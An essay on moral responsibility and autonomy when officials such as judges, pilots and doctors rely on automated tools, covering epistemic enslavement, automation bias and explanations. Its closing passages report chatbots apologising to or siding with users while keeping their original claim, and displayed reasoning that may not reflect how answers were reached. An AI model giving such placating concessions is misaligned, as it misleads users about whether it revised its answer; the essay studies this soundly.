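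Rooksby's example also has a problem that she does not discuss. Suppose the system reports that a runway is clear, the controller disagrees, and the system is right in 99 out of 100 such disagreements. The controller should then think the runway is probably clear, but she should not let a plane land on it. Going round again takes a few minutes and some fuel, while landing carries a one in a hundred chance of a collision. As with the bail judge's 75 per cent threshold, her own opinion should affect what she does even though it is probably wrong. Rooksby is right that the controller can accept something she doesn't believe, but the controller should not accept that the runway is clear when deciding whether to let a plane land.

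### The French police officers

Rooksby's other main objection is that a user who cannot question a system's output may still have a choice about what to do with it. She takes her example from van den Hoven's chapter. Inaccurate computer information led French police officers to believe a car was stolen, and when they saw it, they shot and killed its driver. In Rooksby's brief account, the system did not recommend a course of action to the officers.

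Rooksby grants that the officers were epistemically enslaved on the question of whether the car was stolen. They could hardly have investigated from the roadside how the entry got into the database. But the entry did not determine what they should do about a stolen car. She assumes that they had less deadly options and concludes that they are answerable for the killing, even if not for the false belief.

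She relies on an account of ignorance by the philosopher Ronald Milo. For Milo, ignorance is a valid excuse if the person could not have avoided the act, given what he didn't know, and could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. The officers may meet the second condition, but they do not meet the first, because they could have followed the car or blocked the road without knowing that the entry was false.

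We can judge how far a false output excuses someone by asking whether her action would have been right if the output had been true. If the car had really been stolen, the officers would have been right to stop it and question the driver. If they had done only that, the false entry would fully excuse the inconvenience to him. But car theft alone doesn't justify killing the thief. On the facts Rooksby gives, the shooting would have been wrong even if the database had been correct, so the error cannot excuse the officers.

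Suppose we add to Rooksby's example that the database also wrongly described the driver as armed and as having fired at police the day before. The officers stop the car and he reaches quickly under his seat. If the entry had been true, shooting him might have been justified, so the officers have a much better excuse if they shoot. The more a system's output implies about what to do, the less its user has left to decide. Rooksby allows for this when she says that a person who receives orders from an expert system may have no reasonable alternative to following them.

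Van den Hoven might object that we can't fully separate facts from actions. An officer who thinks a car is stolen will see a driver who speeds up as a thief getting away, when the driver may just be frightened. The false entry has affected how the officer interprets everything that follows. This is a good point, and the entry's influence may reduce the officer's blame, but it doesn't show that he lost the ability to decide what to do.

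A "high risk" label in a bail file is more like the case of the armed driver than that of the stolen car. Formally, the label is only a forecast, but if it were right, detention might well be the correct decision. So a judge who could not have known the score was wrong has a better excuse for detaining someone than the officers have for shooting. She would not have that excuse for setting a bail condition that even a correct score could not justify.

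### Who should check the system

Van den Hoven proposed what he calls meta-task responsibility so that someone would be answerable for disasters. He starts from the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account of task responsibility, the duty to see to it that something gets done, along with a duty to see to it that doing it causes no harm. Van den Hoven adds that anyone with such a task must also see to it that conditions allow her to carry it out without causing harm.

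A bail judge must decide who goes home before trial, and she must not jail people needlessly. Her meta-task responsibility is to make sure she can do both. She might have to find out what the score measures before she starts using it, or object to a schedule that gives her three minutes a case. If she did neither, being unable to check the score on the day does not fully excuse her, just as we can blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting out tired. On this view, epistemic enslavement is at most a partial excuse.

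Rooksby thinks this gives the user too much responsibility. She begins her reply with the example of a man who plans to take the bus to the butcher's every Saturday to buy food for his dog. He has to keep his Saturdays free and know which bus to catch. Rooksby calls these internal meta-task responsibilities because they concern his own abilities and plans. He may also have an external one, which is to make sure that the butcher has meat. She finds external responsibilities far-fetched, even for a man acting alone, unless they require only reasonable steps.

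They are even harder to defend when people work together. Each member of a group is responsible for part of a larger task. If one member fails to do their part, the others must see that it gets done, and they share this duty until the group decides who should do it. Rooksby argues that the same is true of checking the information system. The group may appoint a supervisor or pay for an independent assessment, and once somebody is doing the job properly, the others don't have to repeat it.

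An employer could still assign the checking to every employee, but Rooksby gives two reasons against this, one of which she calls the Demandingness Problem. Employees might notice that a system's model of the world is wrong, but they are very unlikely to find bugs or foresee what will happen when somebody connects the system to another. Even the designers cannot guarantee that the system is free of errors. If employees hire an expert to examine it, they cannot assess the expert's report.

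The Source of the Error Problem is that a user often cannot tell which information in an expert system staff have entered and which the software has generated. A junior employee responsible for the system's accuracy may therefore have to check whether her superiors have entered something false, perhaps deliberately. This is a lot to ask of her, since they can damage her career.

Another reason to give the job to the organisation is that it sees more scores than any one judge does. Suppose a fault spoils one score in 500, and each judge in a court sees 300 scores a year. About 55 per cent of the judges will see no spoiled scores in a given year. Most of the others will see only one, which will look like an isolated mistake if they notice it. But a court with forty such judges receives about 24 spoiled scores a year, so someone who reviewed all of its cases would have a reasonable chance of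 finding a pattern.

Rooksby's argument about groups works best for equals who decide together how to divide their work, and she admits in a footnote that it may be less plausible where only some members decide. In most courts, police forces and intelligence agencies, only some members do. A patrol officer usually has no say in which database his force uses. Even so, it seems more natural to assign the duty to the people who chose the database and could have had it checked than to him. A judge is in a different position if she can adjourn a hearing or disregard a score, because she then controls some of the conditions in which she works.

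Rooksby still leaves individual users with some duties. She observes that most people spend only part of their working day in a niche, so they can spend the rest thinking about how the system behaves and reporting anything odd. They need time and training for this, and somewhere safe to complain, such as an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints centre. She also concedes that giving the duty to the group may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster. She calls this "a different sort of problem", but it is the one van den Hoven was trying to solve.

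The two disagree less than this suggests. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven assigns meta-task responsibility to IT professionals as well as users. In a later handbook chapter, *The use of normative theories in computer ethics*, he emphasizes design. He discusses the philosophers' puzzle about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Engineers often reply that somebody should have built a better railway, and he thinks they have a point. He cites the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that we have a higher-order duty to prevent situations in which people cannot do everything they ought to do. System designers are often best placed to fulfil this duty.

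### Harmful dependence in medicine

Van den Hoven and two colleagues at Delft have since applied the idea of a niche to hospitals. In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) use the term "artificial epistemic niches" for the highly digitised workplaces where clinicians increasingly make decisions. They ask when a clinician's reliance on machine learning in life-critical care becomes epistemic dependence, and when that dependence becomes harmful.

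They count dependence as harmful when a clinician cannot assess on the spot whether an output is sound and is therefore morally obliged to follow it. If she departed from it, she would take a moral risk that she could not justify at the time.

Such an obligation could arise when a doctor on a night shift gets an alert that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient looks well to her, she can't tell what triggered the alert, and the test that would settle the matter takes until morning. In this example, only one alert in five is right, but missing a case of sepsis is twenty times as bad as giving someone antibiotics he doesn't need. The expected harm would be 20 units if she ignored five such alerts, but only 4 if she treated all five patients. She therefore ought to treat this patient, even though she correctly thinks he probably doesn't have sepsis.

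This version of the argument avoids Rooksby's main objections. The doctor doesn't have to believe the alert, since she can accept it in Cohen's sense while still doubting it. She also has a choice, because she could walk away, though it would be wrong to do so. Since the argument now relies on an obligation instead of the supposed compulsion, she doesn't need van den Hoven's original excuse. If the antibiotics harm the patient, she can say that giving them was the right decision given what she knew.

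To explain why the dependence is harmful even if the doctor is doing what she should, Pozzi and her co-authors look at what happens to the status of medical professionals. The sepsis doctor has trained for years to judge how ill a patient is, but in this case her judgement makes no difference to what she ought to do. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) make the related argument that opaque AI undermines what doctors know in high-stakes situations, even though many such systems are very accurate.

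The obligation to comply depends heavily on the balance of harms, and it does not carry over easily to bail. Suppose one in three defendants labelled "high risk" would miss a court date, and that jailing someone needlessly is twice as bad as a missed date. For three such defendants, the expected harm is 4 units if the judge detains them all and 1 unit if she releases them all. She has no duty to follow the label, even if she can't assess it. She can also defend her decision on the spot, because an unconvicted person is normally entitled to liberty unless there is a strong enough reason for detention.

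A security officer who receives an unverifiable alert about a bomb in a station is in much the same position as the sepsis doctor if the alert calls for clearing the building. If it calls for shooting a man on the platform, following it blindly is at least as hard to justify as ignoring it. Harmful dependence in the sense of Pozzi and her co-authors is therefore most likely where acting on a false alarm does little harm and ignoring a true one does a great deal.

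They conclude that designing the niche suitably can address the problem. In the sepsis case, the hospital could have the software display the readings behind each alert, so the doctor can see whether one of them comes from a loose sensor. It could also arrange for a senior colleague to answer the phone at night. With either change, she might find a reason she could defend at once for departing from the alert, and she would no longer have to follow it just because she couldn't check it.

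### Which version survives

The claim that epistemically enslaved users lose their moral autonomy altogether is wrong, as the police case shows most clearly. A more limited claim holds, which is that an official in a niche may be unable to judge for herself whether a particular output is true. If the output is false and she had no accessible evidence against it, she is not to blame for relying on it, unless she could have taken reasonable steps earlier to remedy her ignorance. She must still answer for what she did with the output, as far as it left her a choice.

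A user's loss of intellectual autonomy is also a matter of degree, and two people in the same niche can lose different amounts. *Infringements of AI on epistemic autonomy* argues that autonomy is graded, and that a person can be autonomous partly by working things out herself and partly by trusting others for good reasons. It compares a nine-year-old and a professional editor who both use the writing assistant Grammarly. The child has very little autonomy, while the editor keeps a great deal because she is competent to judge the suggestions. Van den Hoven's definition does not account for this difference. For example, two judges may both be unable to check today's score from a risk tool, but if only one has read studies of the tool, only she can say which kinds of defendant the tool tends to get wrong.

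How long the niche lasts also matters. Rooksby suggests that people think about the system outside their busiest hours, which works if the problem is a shortage of time. The controller can go over a strange reading after her shift, and she will know more the next time she sees one. The suggestion does not work for a judge who uses a secret model and never learns how its forecasts turned out. Van den Hoven's argument is strongest for officials like this judge, who may use a system for years without ever being able to evaluate it.

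## Following the tool against one's own evidence

Van den Hoven worries about users who have nothing to check a system's output against, but people also follow software when evidence against it is within easy reach. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. It can cause errors of commission, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on the advice of a faulty display. It can also cause errors of omission, as when a pilot lets the plane drift below its planned altitude because no alarm sounded, even though the altimeter in front of him shows the drift.

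A mistake counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the automated cue. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore exclude errors by people whose workload gave them no reasonable chance to check, such as Israeli analysts' hurried approval of targets proposed by the Lavender system.

### Saved effort or excess trust

Researchers have explained automation bias in two ways. Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who studied pilots in the 1990s, thought that people stop checking other instruments because checking takes attention and the automated cue is usually right. Linda Skitka and colleagues developed this view in 2000, tracing the bias to limits on what people can process rather than to a belief that computers know better. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) attributed it to overtrust, or trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. A person who overtrusts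 a system may look carefully at the other instruments and still discount them.

Some findings suggest that people follow a tool's advice to save effort. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8 per cent and errors of omission by 33.3 per cent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* found that people relied on AI appropriately when a decision took little mental effort, but tended to rely on it too much when a decision took a lot. But hard decisions also make people less sure of their own answers, so they may rely on AI more out of doubt as well as to save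 effort.

Other findings suggest that people trust automated tools too much. When Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) asked people to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would do at the same task, most expected the automated aid to do much better. Seeing it make mistakes could lower their trust, but an explanation of why it might make mistakes raised their trust again, even though they had been told that it had made twice as many errors as they had.

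The two explanations probably apply to different situations. In Skitka's early experiments, where all the relevant data were easy to see, belief that computers are superior strongly predicted whether people followed a computer's advice against the data. Where information was harder to get, attention and effort mattered much more. A judge who misses a fact on page forty of a bail file may just be saving effort, but that is less likely if the clerk has pinned the fact to the front.

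Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias by whether a person follows the tool despite recognizing evidence against it. Suppose a clerk's note shows that a defendant's score counted another man's missed court dates. A judge who follows the score without opening the file shows weak automation bias, which they regard as negligence. A judge who reads the note, sees that it undermines the score and still detains the defendant because the software is usually right shows strong automation bias. If she instead detains him because she fears criticism in the press, she shows neither, since she isn't acting out of trust in the software.

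All three judges sign the same order, so an experimenter cannot tell weak bias from strong without knowing what people noticed and what they concluded from it before they followed the software.

### The pilots

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied pilots in a simulated emergency. Investigators had recently cited checklist misuse as a factor in several crashes. An electronic checklist could help by tracking skipped items, but the researchers thought it might also create new problems. In the simulation, one engine caught fire and the electronic checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the other engine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the pilots using it did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

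Some pilots in the comparison group shut down the wrong engine in an emergency without any prompting from software, but the electronic checklist tripled the rate. We can't tell why from these figures, because a pilot who never looked at the engine instruments would have shut down the same engine as one who read them but trusted the checklist more. The result is therefore evidence of automation bias, but not of the strong form in particular.

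### The pathologists

Jovchevski and colleagues take their main example of strong automation bias from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25 per cent tumour cells. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye and often disagree.

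Each expert assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, assessed them again with an AI system's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system, very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25 per cent threshold.

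The AI made the experts more accurate overall. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed the threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, so the experts abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in about 7 per cent of assisted estimates. The countdown did not make this more common, with 19 cases under each condition, but it made the resulting estimates worse, off by 27.8 points on average instead of 19.4.

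The study's design doesn't quite support Jovchevski and colleagues' view that the 38 harmful switches show strong automation bias. Their reason is that the experts had already reached the right answer, but two weeks passed between the rounds, and Rosbach and colleagues do not mention showing the experts their earlier estimates. An expert who estimated 24 per cent the first time and 27 per cent the second may not have known that she had changed her mind. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how many of these switches would have happened anyway.

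An expert can also end up on the AI's side of the threshold without deferring to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 in the final estimate and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20 per cent and then saw an AI estimate of 40 per cent would therefore settle on about 29 per cent. She would count as having adopted the AI's answer, even though she treated it as one more piece of evidence and gave her own view slightly more weight. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally reasonable.

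The split between 29 good switches and 38 bad ones doesn't show excess trust either. If every switch had been as likely to help as to harm, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in three. The AI's estimates did influence the experts even when the experts' own estimates were closer to the truth, though less strongly, so the experts could only partly tell good advice from bad. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on human oversight, but failing to recognise bad advice is different from recognising it and following it anyway.

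### The trust game

A game that Artur Klingbeil and colleagues reported in 2024 provides better evidence of strong automation bias, because the players stated their own view just before they received advice. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023) describes the design. One player has some money and can keep it or give it all to a partner, which triples the amount. The partner then keeps everything or gives half back. Players change partners every round, and the first player can see what each new partner has done in the past.

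In the fourth of six rounds, some players also received advice about whether to hand over the money, labelled as coming from an AI or from an expert. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, among players who had judged their partner very likely not to cooperate, 6 per cent handed over the money without advice and 44 per cent did so when an AI advised it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

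A player who hands over 10 euros gets 15 back from a cooperative partner and nothing from an uncooperative one, so she should expect to gain only if the chance of cooperation is above two in three. If she puts that chance at one in ten, then to justify handing over the money she would have to trust that the advice is at least 18 times as likely to appear when the partner is cooperative as when he isn't. She has no reason to think the AI is that accurate. Schreck and colleagues gave the advice only once so that players could not learn from experience that it was more reliable than their own judgement.

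Some players may have followed the advice out of curiosity, or because it gave them an excuse to be generous. More than half of these players still kept their money. The players risked only their own winnings, so we can't infer from the experiment how a judge behaves when she could send someone to jail. It does show that some people will act on an AI's advice against a judgement they have just made.

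### Users who are unsure of themselves

Someone who follows a tool against her own opinion may have little confidence in that opinion. Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that deferring in such cases is rational and therefore not a bias. If so, strong automation bias would be limited to people who follow the software even though they are sure it is wrong, and a sceptic may doubt that such people exist.

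Jovchevski and colleagues argue that overtrust depends on how reliable the system is, not on how confident the user feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but rates his confidence at only two out of four. The scoring system labels the applicant high risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few gig workers, whose incomes are often irregular, but he follows the score because it has usually been right. They conclude that if the decision proves wrong, we can fairly call it biased, however unsure he was.

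The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to distrust this score. That reason would be just as good if he had no opinion about the applicant. But the example doesn't settle the pathologists' case, because they had no comparable warning about particular images. Without such a warning, a user who is less accurate than the system usually has good reason to follow it, and his confidence is relevant if it is a good guide to how often he is right. Jovchevski and colleagues are right that confidence doesn't determine how much trust the system deserves, but a user deciding whether to defer has to compare the system's reliability with his own.

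Some researchers judge whether trust in a tool is appropriate by checking whether the resulting decisions are correct. This works for a long series of decisions but not for a single one. A judge who follows a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time will be wrong in about one case in five, even if she trusts it exactly as much as she should.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the pathology experiment did not explicitly control for confidence, but the experts rated their confidence in every estimate, and Rosbach and colleagues later analysed these ratings. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), and average reliance was about 0.5. Each one-point rise in an expert's initial confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with a drop in reliance of only 0.03, so the most confident experts relied on the AI about 0.12 less than the least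 confident. This effect was barely statistically significant. Experience mattered a little more, with reliance differing by about 0.18 between experts with under five years in the field and those with over fifteen.

Self-doubt therefore seems to explain only a small part of why the experts relied on the AI. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because the analysis covers nearly all the assisted estimates, not just the 38 harmful switches. Those switches could still have come mostly from experts who had good reason to doubt themselves.

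### Too little trust

People also ignore software they ought to follow. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) called this algorithm aversion. They found that people who saw an algorithm make a mistake often avoided it afterwards, even when it clearly outperformed human judgement.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposing tendencies, and suggests that which one is likely to dominate depends on the type of task and the level of automation. Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, likewise finds that neither tendency describes people in general. People may reject useful systems because they find them opaque or distrust the institutions behind them, but they may also rely on poor systems or use them to shift responsibility. Rosbach and colleagues describe even the pathologists as largely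 unwilling to adopt recommendations that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was right.

Public officials might also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) called "selective adherence". They found this pattern in one of their Dutch experiments, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. It did not appear when they repeated the experiment with civil servants, shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to detect childcare benefit fraud. In both experiments, participants followed the algorithm no more than the human expert, which is evidence against a general bias towards machines.

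Selective adherence would be hard to detect in a courthouse. Suppose a judge follows "high risk" scores for defendants she would have distrusted anyway and overrides them for defendants she likes. The tool doesn't control her decisions, but she isn't weighing its evidence either. Her overrides might make her look independent, and the scores she follows make her prejudice look objective. Frequent overrides are therefore no better evidence of good judgement than frequent agreement.

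### Whether strong automation bias undermines autonomy

Jovchevski and colleagues give three arguments that strong automation bias interferes with autonomy. All three are about whether a particular action is autonomous, not about the person's life as a whole.

#### Acting against one's own belief

In an example from Jovchevski and colleagues, software classifies a nodule in a patient's lung as benign, which means sending him home without follow-up. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked for years. Both are well-established warning signs, so she concludes that the nodule is probably not benign. She discharges him anyway because she regards the software as more authoritative than herself. They argue that her action conflicts with her own belief and so fails the proceduralists' requirement of minimal consistency.

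The radiologist's beliefs may not conflict. If "probably not benign" is what she concludes from the nodule's edges and the patient's smoking alone, she can consistently decide that the nodule is probably benign once she considers that the software has a better record than she does. A juror who believes a witness and then changes his mind when he hears the DNA evidence isn't being inconsistent either. The radiologist acts against her own belief only if she still thinks the nodule is probably dangerous after taking the software's record into account.

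This makes the argument hard to combine with overtrust. The more she trusts the software, the more likely she is to adopt its conclusion, and then she no longer has a contrary belief to act against. If she keeps that belief, she may discharge the patient for some reason other than trust, such as to avoid an argument with her department. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the argument doesn't apply to users who are undecided and trust the system more than themselves, but it probably covers even fewer cases than they think.

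#### Failing to revise one's trust

Their next argument is meant to cover undecided users. Gerald Dworkin requires that an autonomous person be able to question and change her motives, and they extend this requirement to beliefs. A person's trust in a system should depend on how often she finds it right, so evidence of errors should reduce her trust. If her trust stays the same however many errors she sees, she no longer governs it.

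Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a reliable tool will sometimes be wrong, and that a sensible user shouldn't lose faith in it after every error. They argue only that there must be some point beyond which ignoring repeated errors shows that she isn't properly exercising her capacity to revise her beliefs. They don't say where that point is, but we can estimate it for a simple case. Suppose a judge thinks a tool is right 80 per cent of the time and learns how 20 of its forecasts turned out. She should expect about four errors. Even if she is right about the tool, five or more would occur 37 per cent of the time, so five errors should hardly change her mind. Ten or more would occur only about once in 400 such sets, so if ten errors don't lower her trust at all, she isn't responding to the evidence.

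This argument is better than the one about inconsistency because it concerns how a person treats evidence over time. But neither the pathology experiment nor the trust game tests it, since participants in the trust game received advice only once and the pathologists saw just 20 AI estimates. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that many people make the opposite mistake and revise their trust too much. The argument also doesn't apply to a judge who never learns of a tool's errors, since she may be fully able to revise her trust.

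#### Ceasing to see oneself as an authority

The argument that Jovchevski and colleagues consider strongest rests on their substantive requirement that an operator see herself as a legitimate authority on her decisions. An operator who defers to the tool against her own evidence may no longer see herself that way. They blame her workplace more than her psychology. People tend to regard computers as neutral and objective. In a 1998 experiment, 84 college students read identical reasoning and rated it as more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system. A tool that usually performs well also earns more trust, which gives it more influence even where human judgement is needed. Rules that discourage disagreement and the gradual loss of skill also make deference more likely.

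This explains how someone could lose autonomy without being irrational. A radiologist whose hospital has treated the software as the real expert for ten years might defer to it for reasons consistent with everything she believes. Her problem is that she no longer thinks her own judgement could count against the software.

But a judge's deference to a tool is weak evidence that she has this attitude. She can think the tool predicts missed court dates better than she does and still be sure that she is the one entitled to decide who goes to jail. If the tool does predict better, her modesty is accurate. It becomes a problem when she extends it to questions outside the tool's forecasts, or when it stops her from acting on good evidence that a particular score is wrong.

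No experiment described here measured whether people saw themselves as legitimate authorities. The closest evidence is the pathologists' average confidence, which rose from 3.3 out of 5 when they worked alone to 3.6 with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also found that those who felt more confident with the AI relied on it more. The pathologists don't seem to have lost confidence, but their confidence may have been in an answer they shared with the AI. Researchers could test this by asking experts how sure they are that they could overrule the AI and be right.

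### Reasons about the case and reasons about the system

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that strong automation bias is a moral failure. They distinguish this from the loss of autonomy, because autonomy concerns how a person should live her own life, while morality concerns what she owes other people. They imagine an operator who says there was evidence against the system's output, but she trusted the system because it had generally proved reliable. She owes the person affected reasons about the case, but has substituted a reason about the system.

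A user may still follow the tool's output, as long as she has made the decision her own by thinking about it critically. One proposal for encouraging this is software that asks users probing questions or shows them evidence against its own recommendations.

They go further and claim that an error by a deferential operator is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine with full authority to decide. The victim suffers the same harm either way, but an institution that puts a judge in charge assures the defendant that somebody will consider his case. A judge who only approves the score breaks that assurance, which a fully automated court would not have given. This is a reason to expect more of her, not to remove her, because even a judge who defers too much may catch some of the tool's mistakes.

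The moral argument applies to people the autonomy arguments don't cover. A judge's deference may be fully autonomous if she has thought carefully about her own limits, is glad to defer and would revise her trust if the tool started to fail. But she still owes the defendant an answer about the clerk's note, and the tool's general reliability isn't one. Jovchevski and colleagues say the argument also applies to some extent to weak automation bias. It does seem to apply to a judge who never opened the file, because she has no reasons about the case to offer.

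Reasons based on a tool's record and reasons based on the particular defendant are not sharply distinct. If a tool has proved accurate for defendants with steady jobs and one old conviction, and the man in court has both, the judge can learn something about him from its record. She can do so only because he belongs to a group, but the same is true when she relies on her own knowledge that people who live with family tend to return to court. Her justification for following the tool is good if she can connect its record to this defendant and answer the evidence in his favor.

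A judge who is unsure about a defendant can often say honestly that she considered his job and his home with his sister, that the tool's score already reflected both, and that she found nothing else to set him apart from the people it had predicted correctly. She can't honestly say this once she has read that the missed court dates attributed to him were someone else's.

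## Knowing when the tool fails and keeping the skill to judge

A clerk's note gives a judge a reason to doubt a particular score, but most files contain no such note. The judge usually knows only how often the tool is right on average, and she can't work out from that whether the score in front of her is wrong. Many accounts of autonomy therefore require users to understand a tool's limits well enough to recognise when it is likely to fail.

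### Missing failure signals

Buijsman and colleagues compare AI systems with other tools on whether users can tell when they fail. Someone who picks up a broken shovel sees the damage before she digs. An MRI scanner is far more complicated, but radiologists learn how it goes wrong. If a patient stops holding his breath, they pause the scan because they know the image would be inaccurate. Pilots learn by heart what to do when a particular light comes on. In the Boeing 737 Max accidents, the pilots did not know what was failing or how to correct it, which Buijsman and colleagues treat as a serious design error.

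AI systems rarely come with such signals. Researchers know, for example, that a system becomes less reliable on cases unlike its training data, and that it may rely on misleading correlations, as the skin cancer programs did with rulers. But a user usually can't tell whether the case in front of her is unlike the training data, or which correlation the system has relied on.

Buijsman and colleagues describe skilled tool use as switching between two modes. A person usually uses the tool without thinking about it, but stops to examine it when something seems wrong. Knowing when to switch takes metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, which works partly through feelings of doubt and ease. Without signals that the tool is failing, a user can feel that a decision is going smoothly when it is going badly. She then can't track whether her decisions serve her own aims,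 which Buijsman and colleagues count as a loss of competence and so of domain-specific autonomy.

AI advice may also suppress doubt directly. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes another team's experiment in which people suspended judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI, but only 1 per cent of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. The experimenters had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. Rewarding accuracy made people with AI advice suspend judgement more often, but still far less often than people without it. Some drop would be reasonable if the advice were usually right, but nobody has tested whether it would be as large. Even a reasonable drop would matter in a bail hearing, because a judge who admits she doesn't know whether a defendant will return to court has a reason to release him.

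### What a known limit is worth

In the earlier example, the tool was right about 80 per cent of defendants and the judge about 70 per cent, so the tool's forecast was always the best. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defendants have recently moved from another state, and the tool has no access to their old records. It forecasts correctly for 745 of the other 900 defendants, or 83 per cent, but for only 55 of the 100 newcomers. Its average is still 80 per cent, so a judge who knows only the average will keep following it for newcomers.

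Suppose instead that she knows the tool is right about only 55 per cent of newcomers. Suppose also that she is right about 70 per cent of them, as she is about everyone else, that half of them would appear in court, and that her errors and the tool's are independent. The chance that the tool is right about a newcomer and she is wrong is 0.55 × 0.30, or 0.165. The chance of the reverse is 0.70 × 0.45, or 0.315. When the two disagree about a newcomer, the tool is therefore right with probability 0.165/(0.165 + 0.315), or about 34 per cent, so she should override it. If she knew only the tool's average accuracy, she would put the chance at 63 per cent and follow it.

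She gets 815 forecasts right instead of 800 when she relies on her own judgment about newcomers. The gain is small for the court as a whole, but errors about newcomers fall from 45 to 30.

Her agreement with the tool is also weaker evidence than she might think. When both predict that a newcomer will miss his court date, they are right 74 per cent of the time. With a tool that is right in 80 per cent of cases, they would be right 90 per cent of the time. A judge who detains people only if they are at least 75 per cent likely to miss their date should therefore release him.

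This works only if she also knows her own limits. If she does no better than a coin toss on newcomers, the tool is right in 55 per cent of the cases where she and the tool disagree, and she should go back to following it. If she knows that the tool is less accurate for some defendants but can't tell which ones, overriding it in 100 randomly chosen cases would result in about 10 fewer correct forecasts.

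### Explanations

The evidence for one obvious remedy, having the software explain its outputs, is discouraging. Buijsman and colleagues cite experiments in which popular explanation techniques did not help users reject wrong outputs, accept right ones, or predict what the system would do with a new case. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Vered and colleagues (2023) in which explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

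Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, describe a study in which some explanations contradicted known medical facts. Some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't", taking a clear sign that the model had failed as evidence of its superior knowledge. Experience may offer some protection. In another study they cite, on diagnosing skin conditions, lay people who saw explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

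Average results can hide this kind of harm. Imagine a tool that is right in 80 cases out of 100. Adding an explanation makes users accept 85 per cent of its outputs instead of 75 per cent, whether or not the outputs are right. Users now accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, so their decisions improve overall, but they catch only three of the tool's 20 mistakes, down from five. An experimenter who counted only correct decisions would call the explanation a success, although it made users worse at catching errors.

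Lack and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alex John London, who compares AI with medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good clinical trials have shown which patients benefit. This supports Nguyen's case for sealed modules, since results from testing the tool on newcomers would help the bail judge more than knowing how it computes a score.

### Displayed reasoning and polite concessions

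Some chatbots also display what looks like their reasoning. A "reasoning model" generates intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, which tends to make the answer more accurate. Lack and colleagues point out that this text does not always reflect the process that produced the answer, and that users often see only a summary of it. They argue that phrases about reconsidering the evidence make the software seem to think, and therefore seem like something a person could sensibly defer to. On their account, people defer only if they also believe the software is superior. These users may then assume that a system that does one narrow task well is also good at related tasks.

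Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. They present an argument but no new experiment, and their recommendation seems too broad for courts. Displayed reasoning often includes claims about the case, which a judge can check whether or not the model used them to reach its output. If the text accompanying a draft detention order mentions two missed court dates, she can look them up and discover that they belong to another man. But if she finds nothing wrong with the displayed reasons, it would be a mistake to conclude that the order must be sound, since the model may have reached it in some other way.

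She might also test a chatbot as a lawyer tests a witness, by telling it that it is wrong. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, did this to 14 models, the most advanced of them from late 2025 and early 2026. They sent prewritten objections, such as "That's completely false", whether or not the model's answer was correct, and classified 32,340 replies. The models apologised to, praised or otherwise sided with the user in 85 per cent of replies, but kept their original claim in 65 per cent. They kept it in 59 per cent of the replies that contained an explicit apology, about a third of the total, and in 68 per cent of the rest.

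An apology is therefore poor evidence that a model has changed its answer, and a user who takes it for a correction may rely on a claim the model never revised. On factual questions, keeping the claim was usually right, because about 96 per cent of the first answers were correct.

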